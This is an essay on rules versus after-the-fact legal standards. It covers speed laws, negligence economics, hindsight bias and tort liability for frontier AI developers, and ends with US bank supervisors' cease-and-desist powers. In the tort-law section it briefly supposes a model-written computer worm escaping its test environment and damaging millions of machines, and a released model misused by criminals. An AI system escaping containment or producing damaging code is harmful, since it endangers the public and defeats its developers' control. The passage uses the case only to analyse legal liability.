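# Regulating risky practices in advance when the standard is applied only after the fact

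## What it means to apply a standard after the fact

Many regulators enforce laws with very general wording. US bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" ones. A firm cannot learn much from either phrase about what it may do in the future. An official or a judge settles the exact meaning later, when deciding whether the words cover something a firm has already done. Lawyers call this kind of law a standard, in contrast to a rule, such as a numerical speed limit, whose meaning anyone can look up beforehand. Some practices are dangerous enough that a regulator ought to stop them before anyone gets hurt, and a law that gets its meaning only afterwards seems poorly suited to doing that.

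### One road under two speed laws

In the mid-1990s, drivers in Montana were subject to both kinds of law on the same road. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1995) set a night limit of 55 miles per hour on open highways other than interstates. By day it set no numerical limit, but required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the vehicle's brakes and weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead. Drivers could check their speedometers to see whether they were obeying the night limit, but during the day they had to guess what a patrolman, and perhaps later a jury, would think of their speed.

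On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was also narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and an occasional frost heave. Stanko had guessed wrong about what speed was lawful, and two juries convicted him. On appeal, the judges asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been lawful there, and he could not give a number. Even for a new car on a clear day, with a dry road and light traffic, he answered that it would depend. About 190 officers were on the road, each using their own judgment about what speed was lawful.

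In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court threw out the conviction. The majority held that the speed clause was too vague to support a criminal penalty because an ordinary motorist could not know at what speed the offence began. The judges disagreed, voting 4–3, as Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998) reported. The majority left the offences of reckless and careless driving in place, although those are also imprecise.

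Montana's legislature adopted numerical limits the next year but kept the standard. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets a daytime limit of 70 miles per hour on ordinary highways, and still requires drivers to slow below that limit to whatever speed is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. Most laws combine rules and standards in this way.

### Timing and detail are separate matters

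Economists take their definitions of rules and standards from Louis Kaplow, a professor at Harvard Law School. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two only by timing. A law is a rule if its content is set *ex ante*, before people act, and a standard if its content is set *ex post*, after they have acted.

Kaplow's usual example is pollution. Lawmakers can publish a list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or they can forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and let a tribunal decide, after a release, whether this one was hazardous. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, adds that the difference is one of degree. It depends on how much a firm can find out before it acts. A partial list moves a law some way towards being a rule. So does a precedent, since a tribunal that explains one decision helps people predict the next.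 Even with no change in wording, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost exactly like a list if everybody knows that the tribunal will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals.

When a law's content is decided is a separate question from how detailed the law is. Kaplow thinks the common view of rules as crude and standards as subtle is mistaken, and he seems to be right. A tax code consists of rules, but it distinguishes far more situations than a jury would if asked only what a fair tax payment was. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, the court looks at a few facts and decides, without a pile of expert studies. If Montana had printed a table of daytime speeds for every combination of surface, traffic and vehicle weight, the law would have been absurdly detailed but still a rule, because the speeds would have been set in advance.

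### When the law gets its content and when the official acts

People use "ex ante" and "ex post" in two senses, which causes trouble in debates about regulation. The terms can refer to when the law gets its content, before or after the conduct, or to when the official acts, which may be early enough to prevent harm or only once the conduct is over. Regulation can be ex ante in one sense and ex post in the other, and driving supplies an example of each combination.

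| | The content exists before the conduct | An official or court supplies the content afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **The official limits what happens next** | Licence under a published test: nobody may drive alone before passing a set eyesight check and road test | Order to stop under a vague standard: an officer takes a truck off the road because its load is not "reasonably secure" |
| **The official responds to what is over** | Fine for breach of a rule: a driver pays for doing 70 in a 55 zone | Negligence judgment: after a crash, a court finds that a driver took too little care and awards damages |

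A bank supervisor facing a risky lending practice is in the same position as the officer who inspects the truck. Nobody told the driver beforehand how many straps a secure load needs, and the officer judged the loading only after the driver had finished. The judgment was therefore ex post with respect to the conduct, but ex ante with respect to the harm, because nothing had fallen off yet.

This removes most of the apparent paradox in preventing harm with a law that officials apply only after the fact. The "fact" is the loading, and the harm is a separate event that comes later, if at all. A regulator with a vague standard can intervene between the two if there is enough time and the regulator notices the practice before the harm occurs. Where harm follows at once, an order to stop comes too late, and only a requirement of prior approval can prevent it.

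The point at which the law's content is settled can still matter, even if the officer steps in before the crash. Kaplow suggests that for licences and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) the difference between a rule and a standard "may be moot", since the decision comes before the conduct it governs. That holds for the truck's next mile, but by then the driver has already bought the straps, loaded the cargo and promised a delivery, all of which he would have done differently had he known how the officer would apply the standard. Kaplow allows for this, saying that his analysis still applies wherever the prospect of a decision affects what people do beforehand. A firm that has spent years on a product may care mostly about that effect.

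### An existing standard is different from a new law about the past

Judging past conduct under a vague standard is different from passing a retroactive law, though the two look much alike and critics of regulators often treat them as the same. If Montana had fined Stanko in 1999, under its new numerical limit, for his drive in 1996, that would have been a retroactive law. Instead, Montana retrospectively applied an old law. The duty to drive at a reasonable speed was already on the books when he drove, with a penalty attached, and only its exact content was open.

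The leading American case on retroactive statutes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, from 1994. Barbara Landgraf left her job at a plastic bag factory in 1986 after a colleague repeatedly harassed her. The law at the time gave her no right to damages. Congress created one in 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the Court refused to apply it to her case. It said the test is whether a new provision "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". If it does, courts will not apply it to those events unless Congress has made its intention clear. The rule exists because people should, in fairness, be able to learn the law and adjust their conduct to it.

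A vague standard formally passes this test, but whether it satisfies the reason behind the test depends on how far anyone could have predicted the decision, and sometimes nobody could. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a utility holding company's managers, who had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing their plans to reorganise the company. They bought openly and without fraud, and no rule forbade it. Converting that stock would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission refused to approve a plan on those terms and required the managers to surrender the shares at cost plus interest, relying on statutory phrases such as "fair and equitable" and "detrimental to the public interest".

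The Court upheld the refusal. It said that "every case of first impression has a retroactive effect", whether a court or an agency decides it, and that the question is whether this effect does more damage than allowing the transaction would. Justice Jackson, dissenting, called the result "administrative authoritarianism".

In *Chenery*, an official blocked something under a vague standard with no earlier rule, and American agencies have relied on the case ever since. *Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon 2024) defends its core but reports growing calls to overturn or limit it, including from two law professors who call applying newly created duties to past conduct "literally Orwellian". Deacon uses "retroactive" more loosely than *Landgraf* does, to cover any new policy that an agency applies to the parties in front of it. He points out that an agency announcing a new policy can often choose between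 fining the firm for what it did and only ordering it to behave differently from now on.

Under *Landgraf*, forward-looking relief such as an injunction is not retroactive. A regulator who stops a practice without punishing it is therefore using a vague standard in the mildest way. The managers in *Chenery* got their money back but lost the profit they had hoped for. An order that looked just as mild on paper would do more harm to a firm that had built a factory around the forbidden practice.

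Kaplow argues that whether a surprise of this sort is bad policy depends on what the regulator has learned. If the government bans a product because it turns out to have been dangerous all along, liability for past sales may be justified, since firms that expect it have a reason to look for the danger themselves. But if the government restricts a pollutant only because farmers have started to grow a new crop that the pollutant damages, the earlier emissions did no such harm, and liability for them would serve no purpose.

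### What rules and standards cost

Standards leave people guessing, but Kaplow argues that they can still cost less than rules. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to do the studies first, while standards cost more to use because each firm has to work out what the law probably requires and each tribunal has to work it out again. A law is written once but used every time someone acts, so rules are better for frequent and uniform conduct, and standards for rare or varied conduct.

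Suppose a government wants factories to dispose of a solvent safely, and one factory in a hundred ends up before a tribunal.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law, once | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Legal and technical advice, per factory | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Tribunal costs, per case | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Average tribunal cost, per factory | $200 | $1,200 |
| Total cost of use, per factory | $1,200 | $11,200 |

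The rule costs $900,000 more to write and saves $10,000 per factory, so it pays for itself at 90 factories. With 1,000 factories, the rule costs $2.2 million and the standard $11.3 million. With five, the rule costs about $1 million and the standard $156,000. Kaplow's example of a case with many firms is dry cleaning, where there are many small shops and none is likely to work out the effects of its chemicals alone. The comparison should use the number of shops rather than the number of lawsuits, because a good rule may produce thousands of acts of compliance and hardly any cases. Kaplow also notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about those of private firms, which in this example would tempt them to keep the standard for too long.

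The calculation so far leaves out the harm. In Kaplow's account, rules also tend to produce better compliance, because firms are more likely to follow the law when they can learn cheaply what it requires. Suppose that under the standard one factory in a hundred misjudges its duty and causes $5 million of damage, and that under the rule none does. That adds $50,000 per factory to the cost of the standard, and the rule now pays for itself at 15 factories. If the damage were $500 million, the rule would be worth writing for a single factory. Rarity alone therefore does not justify choosing a standard when a mistake would be catastrophic.

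But this assumes that the government knows which rule to write. If it writes the wrong one, every factory that follows the rule will make the same mistake. In *Chenery* the Court gave three reasons why an agency might not know which rule to write: it may not have foreseen the problem, it may have too little experience to turn a tentative view into a rule, or the problem may vary too much for any general rule to cover.

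Kaplow is less persuaded by the argument that regulators lack the experience to write a rule in advance. He says a tribunal that waits for a case often learns very little, perhaps one data point, and might learn more from a study commissioned at the start. Governments can also revise rules when they learn more, as they often do with tax and environmental law. This is a good reply where a study is possible, but it is weaker where the practice is too new to study, as new technology often will be.

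### The problem

The regulator cannot foresee all the risks, so it wants freedom to judge each practice as it appears. But the firm wants to know beforehand what it may do, because it has to commit money and time before anyone judges the result. Serious harm may also occur before the regulator judges the practice.

The release of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is a modern example. Only a few companies build such models, and each new one may do things that earlier ones could not, so a simple count of cases favors a standard. The possible harm weighs against one, because if a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies, and an order to stop may be useless after the day of release. The developer also pays for training long before release, and would like to know before it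 starts what the regulator will eventually accept.

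## How firms act when they cannot be sure what the standard will require

A court that judges a firm's conduct after the fact can still influence that conduct, because the firm expects the judgment and plans for it. For example, a railroad's engines may throw sparks into the wheat fields beside the track. If the railroad expects to pay for burnt wheat whenever a jury finds it careless, it will buy spark arresters (devices that catch the sparks) as long as they cost less than the payments they prevent. It will do this even if no official inspects the engines and no rule requires arresters.

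This works well if the railroad knows what the court will demand. Suppose it can choose among five levels of care, with the costs below in thousands of dollars a year. The harm is an average over years with and without fires.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm to farmers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 57 |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | 62 |

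Level 2 is best for the railroad and the farmers taken together. Moving up from level 1 costs 10 and prevents 25 of harm, but moving up to level 3 costs another 10 and prevents only 8. If the railroad knows that the court will demand level 2, and will charge it for all the damage if it does less, then it chooses level 2, because level 1 would cost it 70, level 2 would cost it 20 and level 3 would cost it 30.

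### Uncertainty can make a firm too careful or too careless

Under a standard of "reasonable care", the railroad has to guess how much care is required. Critics of vague standards have long complained that this uncertainty scares people away from useful but risky activities. Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, noted that economists had only recently shown that a vague standard can also have the opposite effect, leaving firms less careful than they should be.

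The best-known explanation comes from Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission that they published as a journal article in 1986. In their model, the firm chooses the level of care that minimises

cost of care + (probability of liability × damages)

where the damages equal the whole of the expected harm. Uncertainty about the standard affects this sum in two ways. The firm may escape liability, so it counts only part of the harm it does. But extra care also lowers its chance of being liable, which gives the firm a private reason to be careful, since somebody else will then bear the loss.

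Either effect can win. Here are the railroad's own costs under two kinds of uncertainty, with the care and harm figures unchanged:

| Level of care | The railroad does not know where the court will draw the line | The railroad will probably escape, whatever it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 1 × 100 = 100 | 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| 1 | 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 | **10 + 0.27 × 60 = 26.2** |
| 2 | 20 + 0.5 × 35 = 37.5 | 20 + 0.25 × 35 = 28.75 |
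| 3 | **30 + 0.1 × 27 = 32.7** | 30 + 0.22 × 27 = 35.94 |
| 4 | 40 + 0 × 22 = 40 | 40 + 0.2 × 22 = 44.4 |

In the middle column, every fire leads to a lawsuit, and the only uncertainty is how much care the jury will require. The railroad chooses level 3, which is too careful. Moving up from level 2 costs it 10 and saves 14.8 in expected damages. Only 0.8 of that saving comes from burning less wheat, and the other 14 comes from cutting the chance of liability from 50% to 10%.

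In the right-hand column, farmers seldom sue the railroad successfully, perhaps because they cannot prove which company's train started the fire. Juries also sometimes mistakenly blame a railroad that did everything possible. The chance of liability falls only from 30% to 20% from the lowest level of care to the highest. The railroad chooses level 1, which is too careless, because the arresters needed for level 2 cost 10 and would save it only 7.45, even though they would prevent 25 of harm.

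Calfee and Craswell express the balance in a formula. Let x be the riskiness of the firm's conduct, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the chance that the court will find x too risky. At the level of risk that is best for society, x\*, the firm's net gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × L(x\*)

The first part is the added harm that the firm expects not to pay for. The second is the increase in its chance of liability, multiplied by the entire bill. A firm is too careless if the first part is larger than the second, and too careful if it is smaller.

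Calfee and Craswell show that a firm may be too careful even if the court is right on average and equally likely to err in either direction, because liability starts with a jump. A railroad that falls just short of the line pays for all the burnt wheat, including what would have burnt had it complied, so it has reason to stay well clear of the line. If it paid only for the extra harm, the jump would disappear, and the railroad in the middle column would return to level 2. But if uncertainty then distorted a firm's level of care, it could only make the firm take too little.

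The size of the penalty also affects how firms act, and the traditional advice for setting it is often wrong. Economists since Jeremy Bentham have recommended raising penalties to make up for offenders who escape, so that if one in four pays, each should pay four times the harm. If courts followed this advice, the railroad in the right-hand column would go past level 2 and choose level 3. Tripling the damages would produce level 2. In the middle column, the court would have to halve the damages to produce level 2. Craswell (1999) returned to this issue in *Deterrence and Damages* and found that the traditional formula sets the wrong penalty under two of the penalty regimes he compared. A regulator who assumes that vague laws need heavy fines may therefore make firms too cautious.

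The more worrying result for catastrophic risks, in an appendix to the 1985 paper, is that if the court's errors are unbiased, firms are most likely to be too careless where they ought to reduce the risk almost to zero. The expected harm at that level is small, so a firm gains little by lowering its chance of having to pay for it. Risk-averse firms will be more careful, since they will pay extra to avoid a lawsuit.

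### Why firms ask for clearer law

As uncertainty about the standard grows, firms may first become too careful and then take too much risk. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reran one of Calfee and Craswell's simulations, in which the best level of risk for society is 500 and the court's cutoff is centred on that number. When the cutoff had a standard deviation of 1, so that the firm knew almost exactly where it was, the firm chose 497. At a standard deviation of 100 it chose 407, which is much too careful. At 400 it chose 500, and at 1,000 it chose 626, which is too risky.

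The chance that the court would approve the firm's conduct fell as the law became vaguer, from close to 100% when the law was clear to 82% at a standard deviation of 100 and 50% at 400. A firm facing the vaguest of these standards would do exactly what society wanted and still have an even chance of losing in court. Across 40 such scenarios, Raskolnikov found that clearer law led firms to choose conduct that was more likely to be lawful. In nine of them this pattern did not always hold, but the exceptions arose only when the law was so vague that even a firm making no effort to comply had at least an 8% chance of approval.

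Clearer law usually made the firms richer as well, which helps explain why large companies lobby for it. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that such companies will even accept a less favourable rule if it is clear. A more uncertain standard makes it more likely that the regulator will reject what the firm has done, but also that the firm has done far more than the law required, for which it gets no reward. Raskolnikov cites a survey of 2,580 businesses in which three-quarters said they would support paying more tax in return for clearer guidance from the tax authorities.

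A vague standard can frighten firms into caution, as regulators sometimes hope and the middle column shows, but the effect may not last. Raskolnikov describes how lawyers who have worked with a vague provision for some years settle on a common reading of it, and how clients who want to spend less press them to approve slightly less caution each time. Unless the regulator says something, firms drift towards positions that are less and less likely to be lawful.

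How much a firm has to guess also depends on what the standard refers to. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to put a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law permits whatever is reasonable, the manufacturer has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the law permits whatever is normal in the trade, it only has to look at what its competitors do, which may be less work than reading a complicated rule. A standard based on normal practice helps less in a new industry with few competitors, where there may be no normal practice yet.

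### What a regulator learns by waiting

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, give a reason for keeping the standard despite the trouble it causes. Kaplow compared the costs of studying a problem before and after firms act, but firms know some facts that no one else does, and a regulator can sometimes learn them by watching what the firms do.

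The paper's example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Suppose extra capital at one bank is worth 50 to the rest of the economy. Providing it costs some banks 10 and others 100, and each bank knows only its own cost. The regulator has to set one requirement for all banks and has no idea what share of them have the lower cost. If it writes a rule now, it must use the average cost of 55, which is more than 50, so it requires no extra capital and gains nothing.

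A regulator can announce that banks must take "due care" and examine them later. Banks with low costs tend to raise capital at once, because each infers from its own costs that other banks' costs may also be low, and therefore expects a strict requirement. Banks with high costs infer that others' costs may also be high, expect a lenient requirement, and wait. The regulator can then count how many banks have raised capital. If more than 55% have, it requires the rest to do so. Otherwise, it requires no bank to do so.

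Some banks will have guessed wrong, and changing course costs each of them another 5. Even so, the standard produces an average gain of 7.6 per bank, compared with zero under the rule. The gain is larger when the regulator knew less at the start.

This depends on corrections being cheap and on there being many small firms. If changing course cost more than 10, the low-cost banks would no longer risk moving first, so all the banks would do the same thing and the regulator would learn nothing. If there is only one bank, it knows that the regulator is watching it. When corrections are expensive, it can deliberately hold little capital and count on the regulator to decide that forcing a change would now do more harm than good. A regulator facing such a firm does better to commit to a rule beforehand. If correction costs are moderate, however, a standard can still beat a rule even with one firm.

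Frontier AI looks more like the single bank because it has few developers. Each developer knows officials are watching it, and changing a model that has already been trained may be very expensive. A developer could reasonably expect the regulator to be less willing to make it start again the more it has spent.

Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows how much good the extra care would do, and they do not count any harm that occurs while it waits, though both matter here. They suggest using a rule to exclude the worst options at the start and a standard to settle the rest later. That seems sensible where the worst option is very bad and easy to describe.

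### Judging a precaution after the accident

Courts are supposed to judge a firm by what it could have known when it acted, but they do so after learning how things turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether knowing the outcome makes people judge more harshly.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a 30-minute recording with slides. In it, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when no boats used the river. Ice or a loose barge might get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Witnesses testified that the river had risen dangerously in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge.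 They disagreed about how often boats broke loose.

Twenty-five students heard this as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. Another 26 heard the same witnesses in a trial. They learned that the city had not hired an operator and that a flood had damaged a bakery in the first winter, and they were told to judge the city only on the information it had when it decided. The remaining 25 heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events might have turned out.

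| Group | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 24% |
| Trial, after the flood | 57.7% |
| Trial, with the judge's warning | 56.0% |

Most people at the trial found the city negligent for a decision that three-quarters of the planners would have made. The warning had almost no effect. In other experiments, people who had to write down reasons why things might have gone differently did somewhat better, but the students in Duluth only had to think of them. Kamin and Rachlinski also discuss splitting the trial, so that one jury decides whether the city was careless without hearing about the flood. They thought this might be the only complete solution, but it would be very hard to arrange, since jurors know that people don't usually sue unless a flood has happened.

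The groups were small, the students did not deliberate as a jury would, and a trial may lead people to look for someone to blame. But later studies support the same conclusion. The Jury Expert describes an experiment by Reid Hastie and colleagues in which people put the chance of an accident at 34% beforehand and 59% once they knew it had happened. A 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found that professional judges show this bias too.

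The evidence for hindsight bias in general is weaker than lawyers often assume. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the effect in a 1975 experiment. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's register of repeated studies lists three attempts to reproduce his result. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021. The other two failed, including one in 2025.

Some of the effect may be reasonable. A flood in a bridge's first winter is evidence that floods are fairly common there, so a sensible person would raise their estimate of the risk after hearing of it. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people judge an accidental wrongdoer more negligent when the outcome is worse, but left open whether this was hindsight bias or reasonable updating. The distinction makes little difference to the city, because it did not have that evidence when it decided and it pays either way.

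Kamin and Rachlinski expected firms to respond by spending too much on precautions. The railroad example suggests that hindsight has this effect only where firms still believe extra care will protect them from liability. If hindsight leads juries to demand one more level of care, the railroad in the middle column moves from level 3 to level 4. But if juries become so harsh that they blame the railroad for every fire, extra care no longer helps it in court. The railroad then pays for all the harm at every level and chooses level 2.

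An official who steps in before any accident is not biased by hindsight, because nothing has happened yet. But that official is in the same position as the planning committee in the study, where only 24% wanted the precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the planners may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm. A bank examiner who objects to a loan that is still being repaid has to overcome that tendency.

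### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between the threat of later liability and safety regulation in advance depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when the firm knows more than the regulator. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit safe firms too. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for the harm or would not be sued. Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best.

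The inability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and its product has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A precaution costing $100 million would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000.

- **For society**, the precaution prevents 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million of expected harm, five times what it costs.
- **For the company**, it prevents 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million of expected loss, a fifth of what it costs.

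The company can pay for only 4% of the harm, so it ignores the other 96% and will not buy the precaution, even if it knows exactly what the law requires and is certain to lose in court. Raising the damages would not change its decision, because it could not pay the original sum. It also gains nothing from a measure that would limit the disaster to $100 billion, because it would still go bankrupt. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Kotowski and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that lawsuits could restrain banks whose failure might damage the whole economy.

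A company has reasons besides liability to avoid a catastrophe. Its managers do not want to kill anyone, and they would lose their jobs and reputations. But these reasons exist without any law, and liability adds little to them once the harm far exceeds what the company is worth.

### Testing the conditions on a frontier developer

In the United States, tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone carelessly injures them or damages their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this applies to frontier AI developers too. They describe a company whose researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company might well be liable for having contained the worm badly. A company might well be liable too if it released a model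 without reasonable safeguards and a criminal used it to write the worm.

The developer usually knows more than any regulator about its own model and what a given safeguard would cost, which is a reason to use liability. But nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe well, and developers will disagree about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the company that releases the most may be the one that most underestimates the danger. The threat of damages cannot correct that mistake, because the company weighs the threat using its own estimate of the risk. Liability for carelessness may also discourage a developer from looking for dangers, since a written record of its findings could help the people who sue it. And governments may know more than developers about some threats, such as what hostile states are trying to do.

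Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. A large developer could pay for a worm that caused a few million dollars of damage, and the threat of a lawsuit should work roughly as it does for the railroad. The same developer could not pay for an attack that killed thousands of people and shut down a country's power grid. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think an enormous bill would be unfair, so the company might not even lose everything it has.

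A developer also has a fair chance of never being sued. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, or which company developed it. Several companies may have contributed to the system, including one that adapted the model and another that ran it. If a criminal misused the system, the court has to decide whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and American states may disagree about that, as they have about gun manufacturers. Some harms, such as interference in an election, involve no injury or property damage that a victim could sue over. Even a strong case can take years, and most cases end in settlements that do little to clarify the law. For such harms, the developer is in the same position as the railroad in the right-hand column.

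Administrative cost is the weakest argument for liability here. Inspecting every dry cleaner in a country is expensive, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a team of specialists to examine each would cost little compared with the harm at stake. Courts would need specialists too. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many of the leading experts have close professional and social ties to the companies, which would be awkward for both courts and regulators.

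Shavell's conditions therefore favour liability for ordinary accidents that victims can trace, and regulation for catastrophes and for harms that nobody can attribute to one developer.

### The best case for liability

Defenders of liability have good replies to many of these objections. Tort law already exists, so it can restrain developers while legislators debate regulation. It also covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A company that wants to weaken it has to persuade courts in many states, which is harder than winning over one agency. Liability also gives developers a reason to do more than a regulation requires, because compliance does not normally guarantee that a court will find them careful.

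Lawmakers could remove most of the guesswork by adopting strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Developers would then not have to predict what a jury will call reasonable. The railroad would pay for all the burnt wheat at every level of care, and would choose level 2 because that is cheapest for it. A developer would also have less reason to avoid studying its own risks, since ignorance would no longer help it in court. The main objection is that AI brings large benefits to people who do not pay the developer for them. A company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back products that would make the world better off.

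Strict liability does not give a company enough reason to take precautions if it cannot pay for the harm it causes, but insurance might. Suppose the law required the $20 billion company to carry $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets. If the insurer could see whether the company had taken the precaution, it could charge $100 million less for the policy when it had. Together with the $20 million the company saves by reducing the risk to its own assets, the precaution would save it $120 million, which is more than the $100 million cost. The policy does not have to cover the whole $500 billion to change the decision. Managers may also take a yearly premium more seriously than a lawsuit that might never come. The United States has required operators of nuclear power plants to carry liability insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

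It is hard to find an insurer that can do this. The insurer would have to price the risk of an event that has never happened, and insurers normally cap what they will pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues also report doubts about how closely insurers watch the firms they cover. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same, the premium makes building AI more expensive without giving developers a reason to be careful.

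Punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation, offer another way around the problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging developers for the catastrophe that might have happened whenever a smaller accident reveals that they were running that risk. Suppose the flaw that could cause the $500 billion disaster also causes about 100 minor accidents for every disaster. A court could then add a hundredth of the disaster's harm to the damages for each minor accident. That is $5 billion, which the company can pay. If the precaution lowers the chance of a minor accident from 20% to 10%, it saves the company $500 million in expected punitive damages, which equals the expected harm it prevents.

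Imposing large penalties for minor accidents is the cleverest answer to the judgment-proof problem, because it collects the money while the company can still pay. But a court would have to estimate how many minor accidents there are for each disaster, with little or no experience of disasters. If an accident did $10 million of damage, a $5 billion penalty would be 500 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional. Legislation might make such awards easier to defend, but it could not override the Court's interpretation of the Constitution.

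The proposal also depends on minor accidents happening first. If a developer's first serious accident is the disaster itself, no court will have been able to make it pay for an earlier near miss. Van der Merwe and colleagues want liability to play a larger part, but say they would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to choose one. A regulator can require every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions before release, even if the developer is sure it does not need them.

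## How bank supervisors stop risky practices before a loss

Since 1966, US bank supervisors have been able to stop a dangerous practice before it causes a loss, under a standard Congress has never defined. Three federal agencies share the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks and insures deposits at nearly every bank. Examiners visit even small banks every 12 to 18 months, so they can find a risky practice while it is still profitable.

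Lawsuits are a weak restraint on banks because a bank, like the $20 billion company in the earlier example, may be unable to pay for the harm it does. Losses that exceed the shareholders' money fall on the bank's depositors and on the Deposit Insurance Fund, which the FDIC uses to repay depositors.

### The powers in section 8

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act gives the agencies several powers over a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice". The text that the Federal Reserve publishes sets these conditions:

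| Power | What the agency must show | When it takes effect | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cease-and-desist order | The bank is engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice, has done so, or is about to | 30 days after the bank receives it | A federal court of appeals |
| Temporary order | Before the hearing process ends, the practice is likely to cause insolvency, drain assets or earnings, weaken the bank or otherwise harm depositors' interests | At once | A federal district court, if the bank applies within ten days |
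| Civil penalty | The bank broke a law or an order, or engaged in an unsafe practice recklessly or knowingly, with further conditions | After notice and any hearing | The agency, then a court of appeals |
| Loss of deposit insurance | The bank engaged in unsafe practices, is in an unsafe condition or broke the law | On a date the FDIC's board sets after a hearing | A court of appeals |

Supervisors rely mainly on the cease-and-desist order. The agency first sends the bank a notice of charges that sets out the facts, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. If the evidence at the hearing establishes the practice, the agency can order the bank to stop it and repair the damage. It can also make the bank sell an asset, cancel a contract, stop growing or hire qualified managers. The order normally takes effect after 30 days. The bank also has 30 days to appeal, but the order stays in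 force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. A bank that consents to an order gives up the hearing and the appeal.

The agency can bring charges before a risky practice begins if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that a bank is about to engage in one. Congress gave the supervisors of savings associations the same power in the 1966 Act, according to the text on the U.S. Code website.

The ordinary procedure takes months, which is too slow if a bank is close to collapse. An agency that has served a notice of charges can therefore issue a temporary order before the hearing. Congress required more evidence of danger for a temporary order than for an ordinary one. The harm must be "likely", a word that does not appear in the test for an ordinary order.

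Supervisors cannot fine a bank for an unsafe practice alone. Before adjustments for inflation, the maximum fine is $5,000 a day for breaking a law, an order or a written agreement with the supervisor. The maximum rises to $25,000 a day for a reckless unsafe practice, but only if the practice is part of a pattern, is likely to cause more than a minimal loss, or brings the bank a gain. The highest fine is $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less. It applies only if the bank acted knowingly and also knowingly or recklessly caused itself a substantial loss or made a substantial gain.

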